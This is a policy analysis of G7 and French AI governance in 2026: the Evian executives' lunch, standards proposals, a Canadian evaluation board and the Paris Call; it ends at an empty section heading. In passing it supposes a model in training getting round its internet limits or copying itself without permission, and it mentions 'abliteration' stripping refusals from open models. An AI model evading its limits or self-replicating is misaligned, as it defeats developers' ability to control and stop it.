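Politico counted eleven chief executives, while the Japanese ministry's list has twelve companies. The difference probably goes back to a list of eleven names that French officials gave out on 12 June. Reuters' *Tech executives to attend G7 summit as leaders address AI, online safety* called that list "non-exhaustive", and it matches the Japanese one except that Domyn is missing. Alternatively, Politico may have left out Alexandr Wang of Meta because he was the company's chief AI officer, not its chief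 executive. The Japanese list is the better one to use, because the ministry published it after the event and the Associated Press report *French president urges US to share cutting-edge AI* (2026), carried by WOKV, also puts Domyn at the lunch.

The companies were chosen for diplomatic reasons as much as technical ones. Every G7 member had a company at the lunch, although nearly eight in ten of the AI companies started in G7 countries the year before were based in the United States (Fortune, 2026, citing Stanford University's AI Index). Two of the guests, Synthesia and Black Forest Labs, are best known for video and images, not general-purpose frontier models. Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia, which supply much of the compute that AI developers use, were not on the list. Bitter (2026), in *The Sovereignty-Cooperation Paradox Shaping the Digital Future of the G7*, reads the selection as a sign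 that the other members did not want to depend on the United States.

### The precedent of 2011

Several writers called the lunch a first, and it was the "first-ever inclusion of frontier AI firms on the leaders' agenda", as the Policy Center for the New South's *Évian 2026* (2026) puts it. But business leaders had attended a summit before. Kirton (2026), in *G7 Leaders–CEOs Cooperative AI Governance*, counts Evian as the second formal session of its kind. President Nicolas Sarkozy of France had brought internet executives in to meet the leaders at Deauville in 2011, when Russia was still a member and the group was the G8.

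Kirton points out that the Evian session also differed from the G7's usual contact with business. Business 7 (B7), the official business group, negotiates a long list of recommendations among its members and presses the leaders to adopt them. At Evian, the host chose individual companies and kept the discussion to one field.

The leaders had also discussed AI before, in 2024, when Italy gave it a whole session. According to *The Company They Keep* (Behram, 2026), the difference this time was that the heads of the three leading labs attended together, as "courted guests" of a forum that had treated them as subjects of regulation. This exaggerates the contrast, because the G7 had never regulated any of them and had consulted companies on both the Hiroshima code and the reporting framework. The actual change was that the executives had access to the leaders themselves.

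### What the executives asked for

Altman's request is the best documented, because OpenAI briefed reporters on his speech. He wanted an international forum that would set "globally accepted standards for testing", analyse AI's capabilities and risks impartially, and give governments a place to cooperate. "Do not cede your responsibilities to AI labs like mine," he told the leaders, a remark Axios confirmed. He also reminded them that OpenAI is an American company subject to American law. The forum he described could therefore not have stopped Washington from cutting off OpenAI's foreign customers as it had cut off Anthropic's.

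After the lunch, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, told reporters that under the proposal democratic countries would work together on AI safety standards, led by the United States. He called standards "an avenue or pathway" to continued access to frontier models, according to Axios' *Trump and AI CEOs discuss global AI rules* (2026). This was the most interesting part of the proposal for the allies because it suggests that countries that accept common standards can expect to keep the models, though Lehane could not promise that on Washington's behalf.

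Hassabis asked for "a U.S.-led standards body" that would work closely with other democracies. Amodei urged the leaders to "resist the temptation to splinter". Axios confirmed both remarks but did not explain how it had confirmed them.

Amodei's other proposals are known only through unnamed participants. Two people told CNBC that he and Hassabis had called for an American-led coalition to shape international rules, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition*. Only one of them gave details, saying that Amodei proposed structured access to frontier models, trade in chips and critical components that would exclude China, and cooperation between countries on the dangers of AI in cyber operations, bioterrorism and intelligence. Anthropic declined to comment. The account is plausible because the company was still negotiating with the Commerce Department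 and had reason to support American leadership in front of Trump and Lutnick.

The Policy Center for the New South contrasts this alliance against China with a more open, global approach from Altman. His phrase "globally accepted" supports the contrast. But Lehane spoke only of "democratic countries", so OpenAI's forum may have been nearly as exclusive as Amodei's coalition.

Politico reported that Arthur Mensch of Mistral saw a commercial danger in common standards, because whoever owned them could become "unassailable" abroad. For example, European hospitals might be allowed to buy only models that had passed a test run by an American-led body. If that body based the test on the methods of OpenAI and Anthropic, Mistral would have to adapt to its competitors' methods and wait for approval before selling to those hospitals. Mistral has an interest in raising this concern, because it gains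 customers when Europeans distrust American suppliers. His warning would also apply to a standard written in France.

Not every European executive blamed Washington for the dispute. Uljan Sharka of Domyn told Politico that the Americans "were pushed and forced to take action" by how Anthropic had advertised its models' ability to find software flaws, according to The National's *G7 pitches trusted partnership to AI chiefs* (2026).

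Aidan Gomez of Cohere told the Associated Press that participants had discussed a "number of proposals" and that "the consensus was we need something". They probably did not agree on anything more specific.

A month later the three American plans had become more specific and further apart. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) compares each of them to an existing regulator:

- Amodei wanted a federal agency that could block a model's release from the start, like the one that certifies aircraft in the United States.
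- Hassabis wanted a standards body that the industry would pay for and the federal government would oversee, like the one for American stockbrokers. It would begin with voluntary reviews before release, which could later become a condition for selling a model.
- Altman wanted an American-led international forum that would certify countries, on the model of the International Atomic Energy Agency.

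Only Altman's plan, as Axios describes it, is mainly international. Under the other two, American officials would make or supervise the decisions, and allies would have to rely on their judgement. Altman's plan has a different drawback for allies, because countries as well as companies would have to pass inspection.

### How the leaders replied

Mark Carney of Canada agreed that the United States could lead a coalition, according to two of CNBC's unnamed sources. His office did not immediately respond to CNBC. Lehane claimed more broadly that leaders from outside the United States had accepted that it "certainly could play the lead role" on standards. He works for a company that wanted this answer, and accepting that the United States could lead falls well short of deciding that it will.

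Macron also wanted common standards, but he said the relevant agencies of each country should start by cooperating on security, so that they had "a smooth government-to-government relationship". In his prepared remarks at the close of the summit, he described a platform for "a number of democracies" and did not mention American leadership.

Ursula von der Leyen argued for partnership by pointing out that Europe was becoming a leading market for AI in industry. Germany's chancellor, Friedrich Merz, hoped for intensive coordination with Washington because the new technologies "should be available for all countries", and said Europe had to catch up. Diplomats told The National that the talks on sharing models were "delicate and evolving".

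Sanae Takaichi, who had put forward Japan's AI principles at Takamatsu in 2016 and was now prime minister, promoted the Hiroshima process. She also raised the serious risks of frontier AI and the need to protect banks, telephone networks and electricity supplies from cyberattacks. She told the others that Japan wanted to host an AI summit.

Trump called the meeting "excellent" at his press conference. He said of AI, "We have to be careful with it, but we're leading China." Axios does not quote him on a forum, a coalition or standards, although the United States was supposed to lead all three.

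### What the leaders agreed in writing

| Request | Result in the agreed statements |
|---|---|
| American-led coalition or standards body | No commitment |
| International forum on testing standards | No commitment; Macron announced a platform in his press remarks |
| Structured access to frontier models | No commitment |
| Chip trade that excludes China | General wording on supply chains and "technology leakage" |
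| Cooperation on AI and cyberattacks | A request to an existing group of experts |
| Online safety for young people | A separate leaders' call |

The G7's *Leaders' Statement for a More Balanced, Durable and Resilient Growth* (2026) is mostly about trade imbalances and energy, and covers frontier models in one paragraph. The leaders asked finance ministers and central bank governors to "further discuss" the opportunities and risks of AI, including in the financial sector, and to consider its effects on productivity and jobs. They asked the G7 cyber expert group, which works on the security of the financial system, to share more information and identify best practices "as appropriate". They encouraged cybersecurity agencies to talk to each other more.

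The leaders instructed named officials only to talk and exchange information. They set no deadline and did not ask anyone to test a model. The emphasis on finance makes sense after the release of Anthropic's Mythos, since a model that finds unknown software flaws could help criminals break into banks. It also suited the G7, which has no common AI regulator, because its finance ministers and central bankers already meet regularly.

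In the same statement, the leaders called on all countries to "avoid arbitrary export restrictions". The phrase appears in a passage on energy and other commodities, so it is probably not a criticism of the order against Anthropic five days earlier. The United States is also unlikely to have agreed to wording that covered AI models.

Macron's platform appears only in his press remarks, where he also said that ministers would finalise the work in September. The participants evidently discussed something like it, since Lehane, Gomez and Hassabis all describe it in similar terms. But without an agreed text, each leader could leave with a different idea of who would lead the platform and what it would do.

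### The phrase about impartial evaluations

Bitter credits the leaders with more than this, writing that they unanimously agreed to data sharing, "impartial evaluations and common standards" in methods for assessing AI models. If he is right, Altman got much of what he had asked for.

The phrase comes from the leaders' call on a safer digital space for minors, and the quotation leaves out the beginning and end of the sentence. The leaders observed, but did not promise anything by it, that scientific knowledge and policymaking benefit from these things, and gave the purpose as "to objectively evaluate impact on minors' safety". Two sentences later, they committed to work with others to "support this research and evaluations". That could lead to a common way of measuring whether a chatbot encourages self-harm in teenagers, but it does not commit any government to common tests for hacking or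 biological weapons.

The wording is unlikely to have come from Altman's speech either. On 29 May, the G7 digital ministers had already adopted principles on minors that called for "impartial assessment and evaluation of risks" and for sharing data with researchers. In a declaration the same day, they also promised to discuss making AI risk assessments comparable. The leaders' phrase combines ideas that officials had been working on for months. A government that wants broader testing could still cite the phrase as a precedent, since a method for evaluating one kind of harm impartially may be useful for others.

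### The call on minors

The ministers' text contains seven principles:

1. Services should check ages in ways that suit the risk and protect privacy.
2. Default settings and product design should protect minors.
3. Governments and companies should prevent child sexual abuse material and the criminal sharing of intimate images, including those made with AI.
4. Parents should have effective controls that are easy to use.
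5. Minors should learn to use digital services critically and to recognise AI-generated content.
6. Companies should assess risks to minors and reduce them.
7. Companies should cooperate with researchers, parents and others, and support impartial evaluation.

The French digital minister, Anne Le Hénanff, said the declaration would allow governments "to be far more demanding" towards platforms, according to CP24. The principles contain no penalties, and the ministers noted that each country might implement them in its own way.

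The G7 leaders were firmer than the ministers on some points. The ministers had named chatbots among their concerns but had no separate principle on them. The leaders wrote in their call that providers should give conversational AI tools protective defaults, parental controls and ways of checking age, all "in a timely manner". They also wrote that companies "must implement effective detection and removal measures" for child sexual abuse material and intimate images shared without consent. The word "must" is rare in G7 texts on AI, although it does not legally bind any company.

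In other places the leaders' text is softer. The ministers had written that recommendation systems, which choose what a user sees next, "should not maximize minors' attention and engagement online". The leaders wrote only that such features "have raised concerns". On marking AI-generated content, they supported "ongoing efforts by the industry" and more dialogue. The agreed text fell short of what Macron, the host, wanted, and he told reporters that he would push for better regulation in this area at European level.

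All five partner countries supported the call. Only three of them, Egypt, Kenya and South Korea, also backed the growth statement.

### Influence on the invitation, the agenda and the text

Macron personally invited Altman, who had never attended a G7 summit, as part of an effort to present France as Europe's leading country in AI, according to Tech Policy Press' *G7 Summit Set to Kick Off Amidst Allies' Widening Rift*. The executives benefited from the invitation whatever the leaders agreed. Two of the three labs were preparing to sell shares to the public, as Constantin (2026) noted in *AI rivals Altman, Amodei, Hassabis head to G7 summit*, and a photograph beside a president is useful to a company that wants investors to consider it indispensable. Altman, Amodei and Wang each posed with Macron in front of the French flag. Altman also met many of the other leaders separately, and a company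 may have more influence in such meetings than in a four-minute speech. Axios reported that he repeatedly heard in those meetings that countries wanted the AI companies as dependable partners.

The executives had moderate influence on the agenda. France had made the protection of minors a priority in February, and by 12 June its officials had listed regulation, AI infrastructure and networks as subjects for the lunch. The American order then moved access to frontier models to the top of the agenda, which no company had wanted. The executives helped turn that dispute into a discussion of standards. A few hours later, Macron described common standards as part of the solution. He may have picked up the idea from the executives, but he had his own reasons to favour it, as his government had asked for comparable risk assessments before the summit.

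The agreed texts show little sign of the executives' influence. Quartz (2026) reported that before the summit Lehane expected technology firms to leave with a package of voluntary commitments, and that he put youth safety at the top of Altman's agenda. The leaders' call fits that interest, but it had grown out of months of work by officials. The softer line on recommendation systems would please Meta, whose income depends on how long people stay on its services, but it could equally result from American objections to regulating companies or from an effort to shorten the text. Proving industry influence would require the drafts and a record of who asked for each change.

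One line in the growth statement gives companies a formal role. The leaders told finance ministers to discuss AI "in coordination with" supervisors and representatives of financial institutions and technology companies. They did not list trade unions, although the same task includes effects on the labour market.

### What other groups wanted

The AI developers did not speak for business as a whole. B7's *Business at Crossroads* (2026), the joint communiqué of the main employers' associations, deals with AI mostly from the point of view of companies that buy it. The associations wanted affordable compute and cloud services and more competition between suppliers. They asked the G7 to keep supporting the Hiroshima process and to avoid separate national rules that make it costly to use AI across borders. They also called on members to consult each other on export controls and coordinate their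 licensing. The US government went against that advice in June, when it restricted Anthropic's models without first warning its allies.

B7 got little of this from the leaders. Neither the growth statement nor the call on minors mentions the Hiroshima process or investment in compute. The associations also asked for a tool that small firms could use to judge how ready they are for AI. The digital ministers had already supported one in May, before B7 issued its communiqué, so the match is better evidence of shared interests than of influence.

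Y7 (2026), the official youth group, went further and urged the leaders to develop an international framework for both civil and military uses of AI, with mechanisms to ensure that governments carry it out. The leaders agreed to nothing similar. The published guest lists for the lunch name no union, consumer organisation or charity, even though child safety and job losses were among the subjects discussed.

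### Should the executives have been there?

Kirton argues that the executives were worth inviting because no G7 leader is an expert on AI and Mythos had shown all the leaders how vulnerable their computer systems were. He also thought the executives could tell Trump that the United States could not protect itself or stay ahead of China without help from its allies, which Trump might not accept from other governments. Amodei's remark about splintering suggests that at least one executive tried to make this point.

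There is also a practical argument for meeting the executives. A government may need years to pass a law on chatbots, while a developer can change the default settings for teenagers in an afternoon, so the leaders could have achieved something quickly by using the lunch to get specific promises. They apparently got none. Macron announced no commitments by the companies at the close of the summit. The Policy Center for the New South writes that "leaders and executives committed" to a stronger approach to protecting minors, but only the leaders issued the call for one.

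Meta and Mistral each had a representative at the lunch with the G7 leaders, though neither company had filed a report under the Hiroshima code. The leaders could have asked both to promise to complete the code's questionnaire, which would have taken the companies only a few weeks of staff time.

The main objection to the lunch is that the executives were helping to design the oversight of their own products. Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) calls their proposal "obviously self-serving", since companies that sell worldwide save money if every country has the same rules. It argues that if the standards cover only technical matters, governments can appear to act while the companies avoid questions about competition, jobs and their control of compute. The criticism is a little more striking because Google and Meta both give money to Brookings.

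The developers have an interest in the proposal, but it could still be a good one. A small hospital software firm would also benefit from having to pass one test instead of eight, as would a government that cannot afford its own testing institute. But the developers know far more than anyone else at the lunch about what a test can detect. They could favour tests that their own models already pass, and a head of government would be unlikely to notice.

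Brookings recommends that the G7 accept the offer only if governments and civil society help write the standards and the standards are enforceable. It cites the Financial Action Task Force, which the G7 set up in 1989 to fight money laundering. The task force cannot fine anyone, but banks become wary of countries it blacklists. Brookings' other example is the Basel Committee, which sets rules on bank capital that national regulators enforce. Brookings wrongly says that G7 leaders created the committee after the 2008 financial crisis. It dates from 1974, but the error doesn't affect the point about enforcement.

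Both bodies consist of public authorities, which consult the banks but do not give them a vote. The same arrangement could work for frontier models. Developers would explain their systems and comment on draft tests, while officials would decide what counts as a pass. The finance ministers could start small, without waiting for a new institution. The leaders told them to involve technology companies in their talks on AI, and that instruction does not prevent them from inviting unions and independent researchers too.

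## What governments did in the five months after Evian

Two texts on frontier models followed the Evian summit, both on France's initiative. The first is a chair's statement that France issued after the G7's digital ministers met online on 20 October 2026. It commits nobody to anything. The second, the Paris Call for AI safety and security, launched on 9 November, contains firmer promises, but it is not a G7 text and the United States did not sign it. Canada proposed an international board to examine models before release but did not name any government that had agreed to join.

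### The September deadline

Macron had said at Evian that ministers would finalise his platform for frontier models in September, but the other governments had not agreed to that deadline. Evan Solomon, Canada's AI minister, spoke to his G7 counterparts on 22 September, according to CP24's *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization* (2026). It is unclear whether this was a formal meeting or a call, and the G7 does not seem to have issued a text afterwards.

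The digital ministers held their formal meeting on 20 October. Akinai, in Nihon Jiji Shimbun, calls it a follow-up to both the May ministerial and the summit, so it was probably the meeting planned for September, held a month late. Akinai describes the chair's statement at length but mentions no platform for frontier models, only a possible high-level group. The platform France proposed that day was for scientific cooperation on the risks young people face online.

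### Canada's technology stability board

In mid-September Carney, who chaired the Financial Stability Board (FSB) from 2011 to 2018, said that a similar global body for "technology stability" would make sense. Solomon then put the idea of a "technology stability board" to the other G7 ministers.

The G20 created the FSB in 2009, during the financial crisis, to replace a smaller forum the G7 had set up ten years earlier. It brings together finance ministries, central banks and regulators from the main economies, with a small secretariat in Basel. Its members look for weaknesses that could spread from one country's banks to another's, agree on common standards and review whether each member has put them into practice. Every year the FSB publishes a list of the banks whose failure would do most damage to the world economy, and national regulators make those banks hold more capital. The FSB cannot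 fine a bank or overrule a government, so it depends on its members to apply the agreed standards at home.

According to Solomon, the new board would evaluate AI models before their release. The FSB, by contrast, leaves the supervision of individual banks to national authorities and never decides whether a bank may sell a new product. A board that followed the FSB closely would agree on how to test frontier models, compare results and warn members about dangers that could cross borders, but would leave the testing to national bodies such as Britain's AI Security Institute.

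Solomon's version would be harder to build. The board would need to hire or borrow testers and get access to unreleased models, most of which belong to American companies. In late September the White House was asking those companies to stop giving new models even to the British institute. Solomon's published remarks also leave open what would happen after a bad result. The board might publish a warning, advise its members not to buy the model or order the developer to wait. An order would require new laws in most member countries, and the United States would be the least likely to pass one.

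Another weakness in the comparison with finance is that the FSB relies on every member having a bank regulator that can turn a common standard into a rule. For frontier models, only the EU has anything similar, in its AI Office. Canada itself has no binding law on these models, so it could not enforce the board's standards at home.

Still, Canada has a good argument about timing. Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, pointed out in June that the FSB came out of the financial crisis. In *Agents of change*, Breeden (2026) said, "We shouldn't wait for a crisis to build the cooperation we need." She was speaking about AI in finance, three months before Carney's remark, and was not endorsing his proposal.

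No other government has clearly endorsed the board. Solomon also discussed AI safety with other G20 countries on 18 September, but he named no supporters. The Paris Call, which Canada signed in November, refers only to "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help". The other signatories could have mentioned the board there if they had wanted it. At least one large developer might accept something like it, since it resembles the testing forum that Sam Altman of OpenAI had asked for at Evian.

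### The digital ministers' meeting of 20 October

All seven members, the EU and the OECD took part in the October meeting. The five partner countries from Evian joined only for the discussion of minors. France then issued its chair's statement on the security of frontier models. Akinai describes the statement from the Japanese government's provisional translation.

The chair divided the risks into two groups. The first covered cybersecurity problems and unintended behaviour by the models, which could lead to a loss of control, where people can no longer direct or stop a system. The second covered misuse by hostile actors, for cyberattacks or to develop chemical, biological or radiological capabilities. As in May, nuclear weapons were not included.

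The G7 ministers' May declaration gave "design flaws or cybersecurity vulnerabilities" as examples of what could go wrong with AI. By September, CP24 noted, warnings about the danger of AI to humans had caused worldwide alarm, and a month later the chair's summary referred, in less technical terms, to loss of control. France could include this in a summary of a meeting that the Americans attended, which would have been hard to imagine at Kananaskis the year before, though the Americans did not necessarily agree with every word.

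The ministers also discussed what developers could do to find, assess and reduce risks at every stage of a model's life, including before release, which the Hiroshima code already covers. The chair added that the members' own approaches were converging. That is generous, given that the EU can fine developers while the United States relies on a voluntary framework it has not published. The claim is easier to defend if it refers only to methods, since most members now expect some testing before release.

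The chair wrote that G7 members need a coordinated way to identify and understand incidents and share information about them. Suppose a model being tested in California breaks into a German company's network. The German authorities might first hear of it from the company, the developer, the US government or a newspaper. With a shared procedure, they would know whom to call and what the developer had to tell them. But the chair only recorded the need for an approach, and Akinai reports no definition of an incident, deadline or contact point.

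France suggested drawing on existing work for all of this rather than creating a new institution. That work would come from the international network of AI safety institutes, the OECD, the Hiroshima reporting framework and standards bodies (ISO and IEC globally, ETSI and CEN-CENELEC in Europe). Developers and independent experts would cooperate voluntarily. Akinai thinks this approach suits Japan, which can contribute a framework it already runs and avoid a contest over who leads a new body. Japan's communications minister, Hisayuki Fujii, offered to work with the other members and the OECD on assessing risks and sharing information.

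### Four channels and a possible high-level group

In a footnote, the chair listed four existing G7 channels that deal with AI security. Each has different officials and reports to different ministers.

| Channel | Who takes part | Main work |
|---|---|---|
| Digital and technology working group | Officials from the digital track | Prepares the digital ministers' meetings and texts |
| Cybersecurity Working Group | National cybersecurity agencies | Shares information on threats, infrastructure and standards |
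| Cyber expert group | Finance ministries, central banks and financial supervisors | Protects banks and markets from cyberattacks |
| Ise-Shima Cyber Group | Officials from the foreign affairs track | Discusses how states should behave online |

The Cybersecurity Working Group has done the work most directly useful to engineers. Germany and Italy negotiated its guidance on a "software bill of materials" for AI, which is a list of an AI system's parts. With it, a hospital can quickly check whether a newly discovered flaw affects the system it uses. The agencies published the guidance in mid-May 2026. At their Paris meeting later that month, they discussed attackers who use AI and attacks on AI systems, such as tampering with a model or stealing its data, according to the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group's declaration (2026). They also wanted organisations to patch the most critical flaws first,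 because AI now helps people find so many flaws.

A single dangerous model could concern all four channels at once. If it found a serious flaw in software that most banks use, financial supervisors would want to protect the banks and cyber agencies would want to warn the software's maker. Digital ministries would talk to the AI developer, and diplomats would get involved if a foreign state were exploiting the flaw. Each group would have part of the information, and none has authority over the others.

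A dedicated high-level group could coordinate the four channels, especially when a serious problem develops quickly. France described it only as one of several options that G7 members had been able to consider, and did not announce who would sit on it, its mandate or a date for a decision. The group would also be awkward to staff. Akinai points out that Japan would first have to settle which ministries take part, since several are responsible for the four channels. The other governments presumably have the same problem.

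### Why France's statement binds nobody

In May the ministers wrote as "We, the G7 Digital and Technology Ministers", so their modest promise of talks on risk assessments came from all of them. In October, France reported only that ministers had discussed measures and that members had considered options, so a government could later refuse to join a high-level group without breaking a commitment.

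France separated some of its own views from the group's. According to Akinai's account, the statement attributes to "the French presidency" alone the observation that the risks and opportunities of frontier models are inherently global. Another member may have objected to it, perhaps because a global problem seems to call for global rules, or the drafters may just have been careful.

It is also unclear why France issued only a chair's statement. The members may have failed to agree on a declaration, which would show how far apart they were. Or France may not have tried to negotiate one for a short online meeting. In that case, the lack of a declaration would be little evidence of the members' views, and a later meeting could still turn the same ideas into commitments.

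### What the Paris Call promises

Three weeks later Macron gathered governments, companies and researchers at the Élysée Palace and by video. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* that about 50 people took part, including Altman, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Brad Smith of Microsoft. The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, also joined.

The signatories are "committed to establishing a common framework" for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. Among these risks they list cyberattacks, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The G7 ministers had left out nuclear weapons. The signatories also agreed to publish their evaluation results in a standard format and to create a public repository, which could contain test methods and the results of stress tests. This would be an improvement on the Hiroshima reports, which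 contain few test scores. But signatories have to publish only "non-sensitive" findings, and each can apparently decide what is sensitive.

The promise on safety standards looks the strongest, but what it requires depends on the country. The signatories "commit to ensure strict compliance" with standards that competent national authorities have set or recognised, under those authorities' oversight and with independent evaluation. For a French company, those standards include the EU's. A developer in a country whose authorities have set no standards for frontier models can keep the promise without doing anything new.

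Developers made some promises of their own:

- They will disclose their models' capabilities, limits and known risks.
- They will support outside evaluation, "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements".
- They will have ways to shut a model down, including while they are training it or using it internally.

The last of these helps to fill the Hiroshima code's gap on unreleased models. A developer that keeps a dangerous model for its own researchers now has to be able to stop it, but doesn't have to do so at any particular point. If a model in training got round the limits on its internet access, the developer would decide whether to pause training and for how long.

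The shutdown promise covers only operations within the developer's control, so it does not apply to models that others have downloaded. Developers also acknowledged the danger of "abliteration", which alters an open model's weights so that it no longer refuses harmful requests, but they promised no measures against it. They wanted to preserve the benefits of open models for research.

The Call commits governments and companies to information sharing and early warning systems for incidents, but in the detailed passage they only "recognize the value" of agreeing on how to classify incidents and of reporting serious ones in time. Governments made one promise that outsiders could check fairly easily, which is to offer "secure and confidential channels" through which employees and others can report serious risks without fear of retaliation. The Call sets no date for this, but a journalist can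 ask any of the governments whether its channel is open.

CeSIA, a French AI safety organisation, complained that the Call has no means of enforcement, and Stanciuc notes that it contains no shared limits on risk. Both points are fair. A shared limit might be a rule that nobody trains a model further once it can copy itself to other computers without permission. The Call has no such rule, no penalties and no body to check on the signatories. But several of its promises go further than anything the G7 had agreed on frontier models, and the companies' employees can now publicly hold their employers to them.

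The wording was apparently still changing on the day. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) calls for immediate results in transparency, incident reporting and risk management. The Élysée's version, *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), adds "verification" to that list. The addition changes little, because nobody was given the job of verifying anything.

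### Who signed it

On 9 November the Canadian list named six governments: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. By the next morning Japan, the United Kingdom and Sierra Leone had joined them, according to Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026). The United States, Germany, Italy and the EU were on neither list. The Call was still open to new endorsements.

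The companies that signed included Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Cohere, Hugging Face, Black Forest Labs, Domyn and Synthesia. Google and Meta did not sign, although both had attended the Evian lunch. Sakana AI of Japan appears on the Canadian list but not on the Dutch one, and the reason is unclear. The Canadian list also has four research and civil society organisations, including LawZero, which the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio founded.

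Macron wrote on X that he had obtained commitments "from everyone" ("de tous"). This was an exaggeration, since Bessent took part but the US government did not sign. Washington's reasons are unclear, but the signatories call for a "clear, understandable, and predictable regulatory framework", independent evaluation and clear liability for large-scale harm, and the Trump administration had resisted talk of regulating companies all year. The absence of Germany, Italy and the EU is harder to explain, since European law already requires much of what the Call contains. The German developer Black Forest Labs and the Italian developer Domyn did sign.

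### The Paris Call and the G7

The Call has links to the G7. France held the presidency when it hosted the meeting, and the signatories cite the Hiroshima process and the "G7 Evian AI meeting" as groundwork. They also repeat, almost word for word, the French presidency's October observation that frontier models cross borders in their "development, deployment and impact". Eight more governments thus endorsed in November a view that France had presented only as its own in October.

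But the Call is not a G7 agreement. More than half of the governments that signed it are outside the group, and three members and the EU did not sign. Intelligence Online's *Raout élyséen sur la sécurité de l'intelligence artificielle* (2026) described the meeting beforehand as part of a programme called Global Tech Thinkers. France could easily have involved the whole G7, because the group's foreign ministers met in Paris on 9 and 10 November and issued their own text, France Diplomatie's *Joint declaration following the G7 Foreign Ministers Meeting in Paris* (2026). France instead chose a format in which no member could block the Call. Canada and France did much the same in 2018, when they announced their plan for an AI panel without waiting for the other members.

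The Call partly matches the platform that Macron promised at Evian. Its signatories do not use the word "platform", but they commit to "establishing a structured framework for cooperation", which is close. In June Macron had spoken of a number of democracies, but the signatories include Bahrain, which hardly fits that description. More importantly, he had wanted shared access to American models and common standards with the United States, which produces most of the models. The Call does not include the United States, so it can help its members compare tests but does not guarantee that they can keep using the models they have tested. Its founding text also provides for no secretariat, budget or date for a next meeting.

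### Finance ministers, central banks and cyber experts

Finance officials had already begun part of the work that the leaders gave them at Evian. According to Mondo Visione's *Discussions On The Second Day Of The G7 Finance Ministers* (2026), Japan's finance minister, Satsuki Katayama, told reporters that the finance ministers and central bank governors had agreed in Paris on 19 May to strengthen their exchange of information because of models such as Anthropic's Mythos. The leaders' request four weeks later gave this work more weight and added the effects of AI on productivity and jobs.

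Breeden's speech of 30 June illustrates what central bankers have to discuss. Her most immediate worry was the ability of AI agents to find flaws in software. Defenders can use the same tools, but then every bank, supplier and telephone company has to install many patches quickly. An attacker can study a patch to work out which flaw it repairs and then attack anyone who has not installed it. Installing patches in a hurry is also risky, because a faulty one can itself cause an outage, as an update by the security company CrowdStrike did in 2024.

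Breeden asked whether banks should be able to take over one another's basic services during an attack, as Ukrainian banks arranged to do in 2022. She also asked whether the most important firms should be required to keep completely separate backup systems or be able to rebuild their core systems from nothing. These rules would be expensive, and would work better if several countries adopted them together, because large banks share suppliers across borders. The G7 is a sensible place to discuss them, though Breeden was raising questions for regulators, not announcing G7 policy.

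Much of the activity she described took place outside the G7 or before Evian. British authorities had told financial firms in May how to prepare for attacks that use frontier models. The FSB opened a consultation on responsible uses of AI in finance on 10 June. The Bank of England was also working with the German central bank and the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, to simulate AI agents that trade in financial markets and find out what makes them all buy or sell at once.

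It is unclear whether the cyber expert group has produced the best practices that the leaders asked for. Even if it has published nothing, it may have done some work, since officials would have good reasons to keep details of unrepaired flaws in banks secret. The leaders also worded their request loosely, so outsiders have little to measure the group against.

The leaders had also encouraged cybersecurity agencies to talk more within existing G7 groups. The week after the summit, the heads of the agencies in the Five Eyes intelligence alliance issued a warning about AI and cyberattacks. Breeden quoted them as saying that "the timeline is not years, it is months". Three G7 members (the United States, Britain and Canada) belong to that alliance and can apparently act together quickly without the G7, so Japan and the continental European members have more to gain from the G7's own groups.

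### The Evian promises in December 2026

| Promise | Source | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A platform on frontier models for a number of democracies | Macron's press remarks | No G7 platform; the Paris Call covers part of the idea without the United States |
| Ministers to finalise the work in September | Macron's press remarks | Digital ministers met on 20 October; chair's statement only |
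| Finance ministers and central banks to discuss AI further | Leaders' statement | Information exchange agreed in May; later results unclear |
| Cyber expert group to share information and identify best practices | Leaders' statement | Results unclear |
| More dialogue between cybersecurity agencies | Leaders' statement | Second working group meeting planned for autumn; high-level group only an option |
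| Support for research on minors' safety online | Leaders' call | France proposed a scientific platform in October; talks to follow |
| Ministers to assess progress on minors by the end of the year | Leaders' call | Ministers discussed the subject in October; deadline not yet past |

The trusted partners scheme is not in the table because the leaders discussed it but never promised it. The work on minors was arguably in the best position because it had a leaders' text, a deadline and a specific proposal for the next step, and the five partner countries were taking part.

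### The American presidency in 2027

The United States takes over the G7 presidency in January 2027, and little is certain about what it will do on AI. It will also chair the Cybersecurity Working Group, whose member agencies planned to finish the French programme at their autumn meeting. The group's current priorities include AI, telecommunications and the switch to encryption that can withstand quantum computers. American officials could continue this work without accepting any common rules for AI developers.

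The best clue to how an American presidency would handle AI in the G7 is the G20, which the United States chaired in 2026. G20 innovation ministers met in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, in early September and called on countries not to introduce regulations that would hinder innovation, including in AI, according to Adnkronos' *G20 Ministers Call for Curbing AI Development Regulations* (2026). They also said that technologies should be "secure and reliable". An American G7 presidency might well take the same line, giving plenty of attention to cyber defence and adoption and little to common standards.

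A high-level group would then depend on a host that has shown no public enthusiasm for it. Washington could still find one useful, for example to warn allies quickly about a dangerous model or to coordinate against Chinese hackers. Bessent's presence at the Paris meeting suggests that the administration at least wants to know what the others are planning.

After the Paris meeting, Britain wanted to raise international AI standards at the G20 in 2027, when it holds the presidency, according to Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l’IA* (2026). A G20 agreement could include China, which has not signed the Paris Call, but Amodei and others at Evian had wanted the United States and its allies to write the rules first.

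## Whether G7 members keep their AI promises

The G7 Research Group at the University of Toronto gives members high marks for keeping their promises on AI, with published averages of 74, 91 and 92 percent, depending on which promises and years it includes. The scores are good evidence that governments act on the subjects they make promises about, but weak evidence that the promises were demanding or that the G7 caused the action. The sample is also small, since the group has scored only seven of the roughly 105 commitments on AI that leaders made between 2018 and 2025, or eight if one includes a promise on digital divides.

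### How a promise becomes a score

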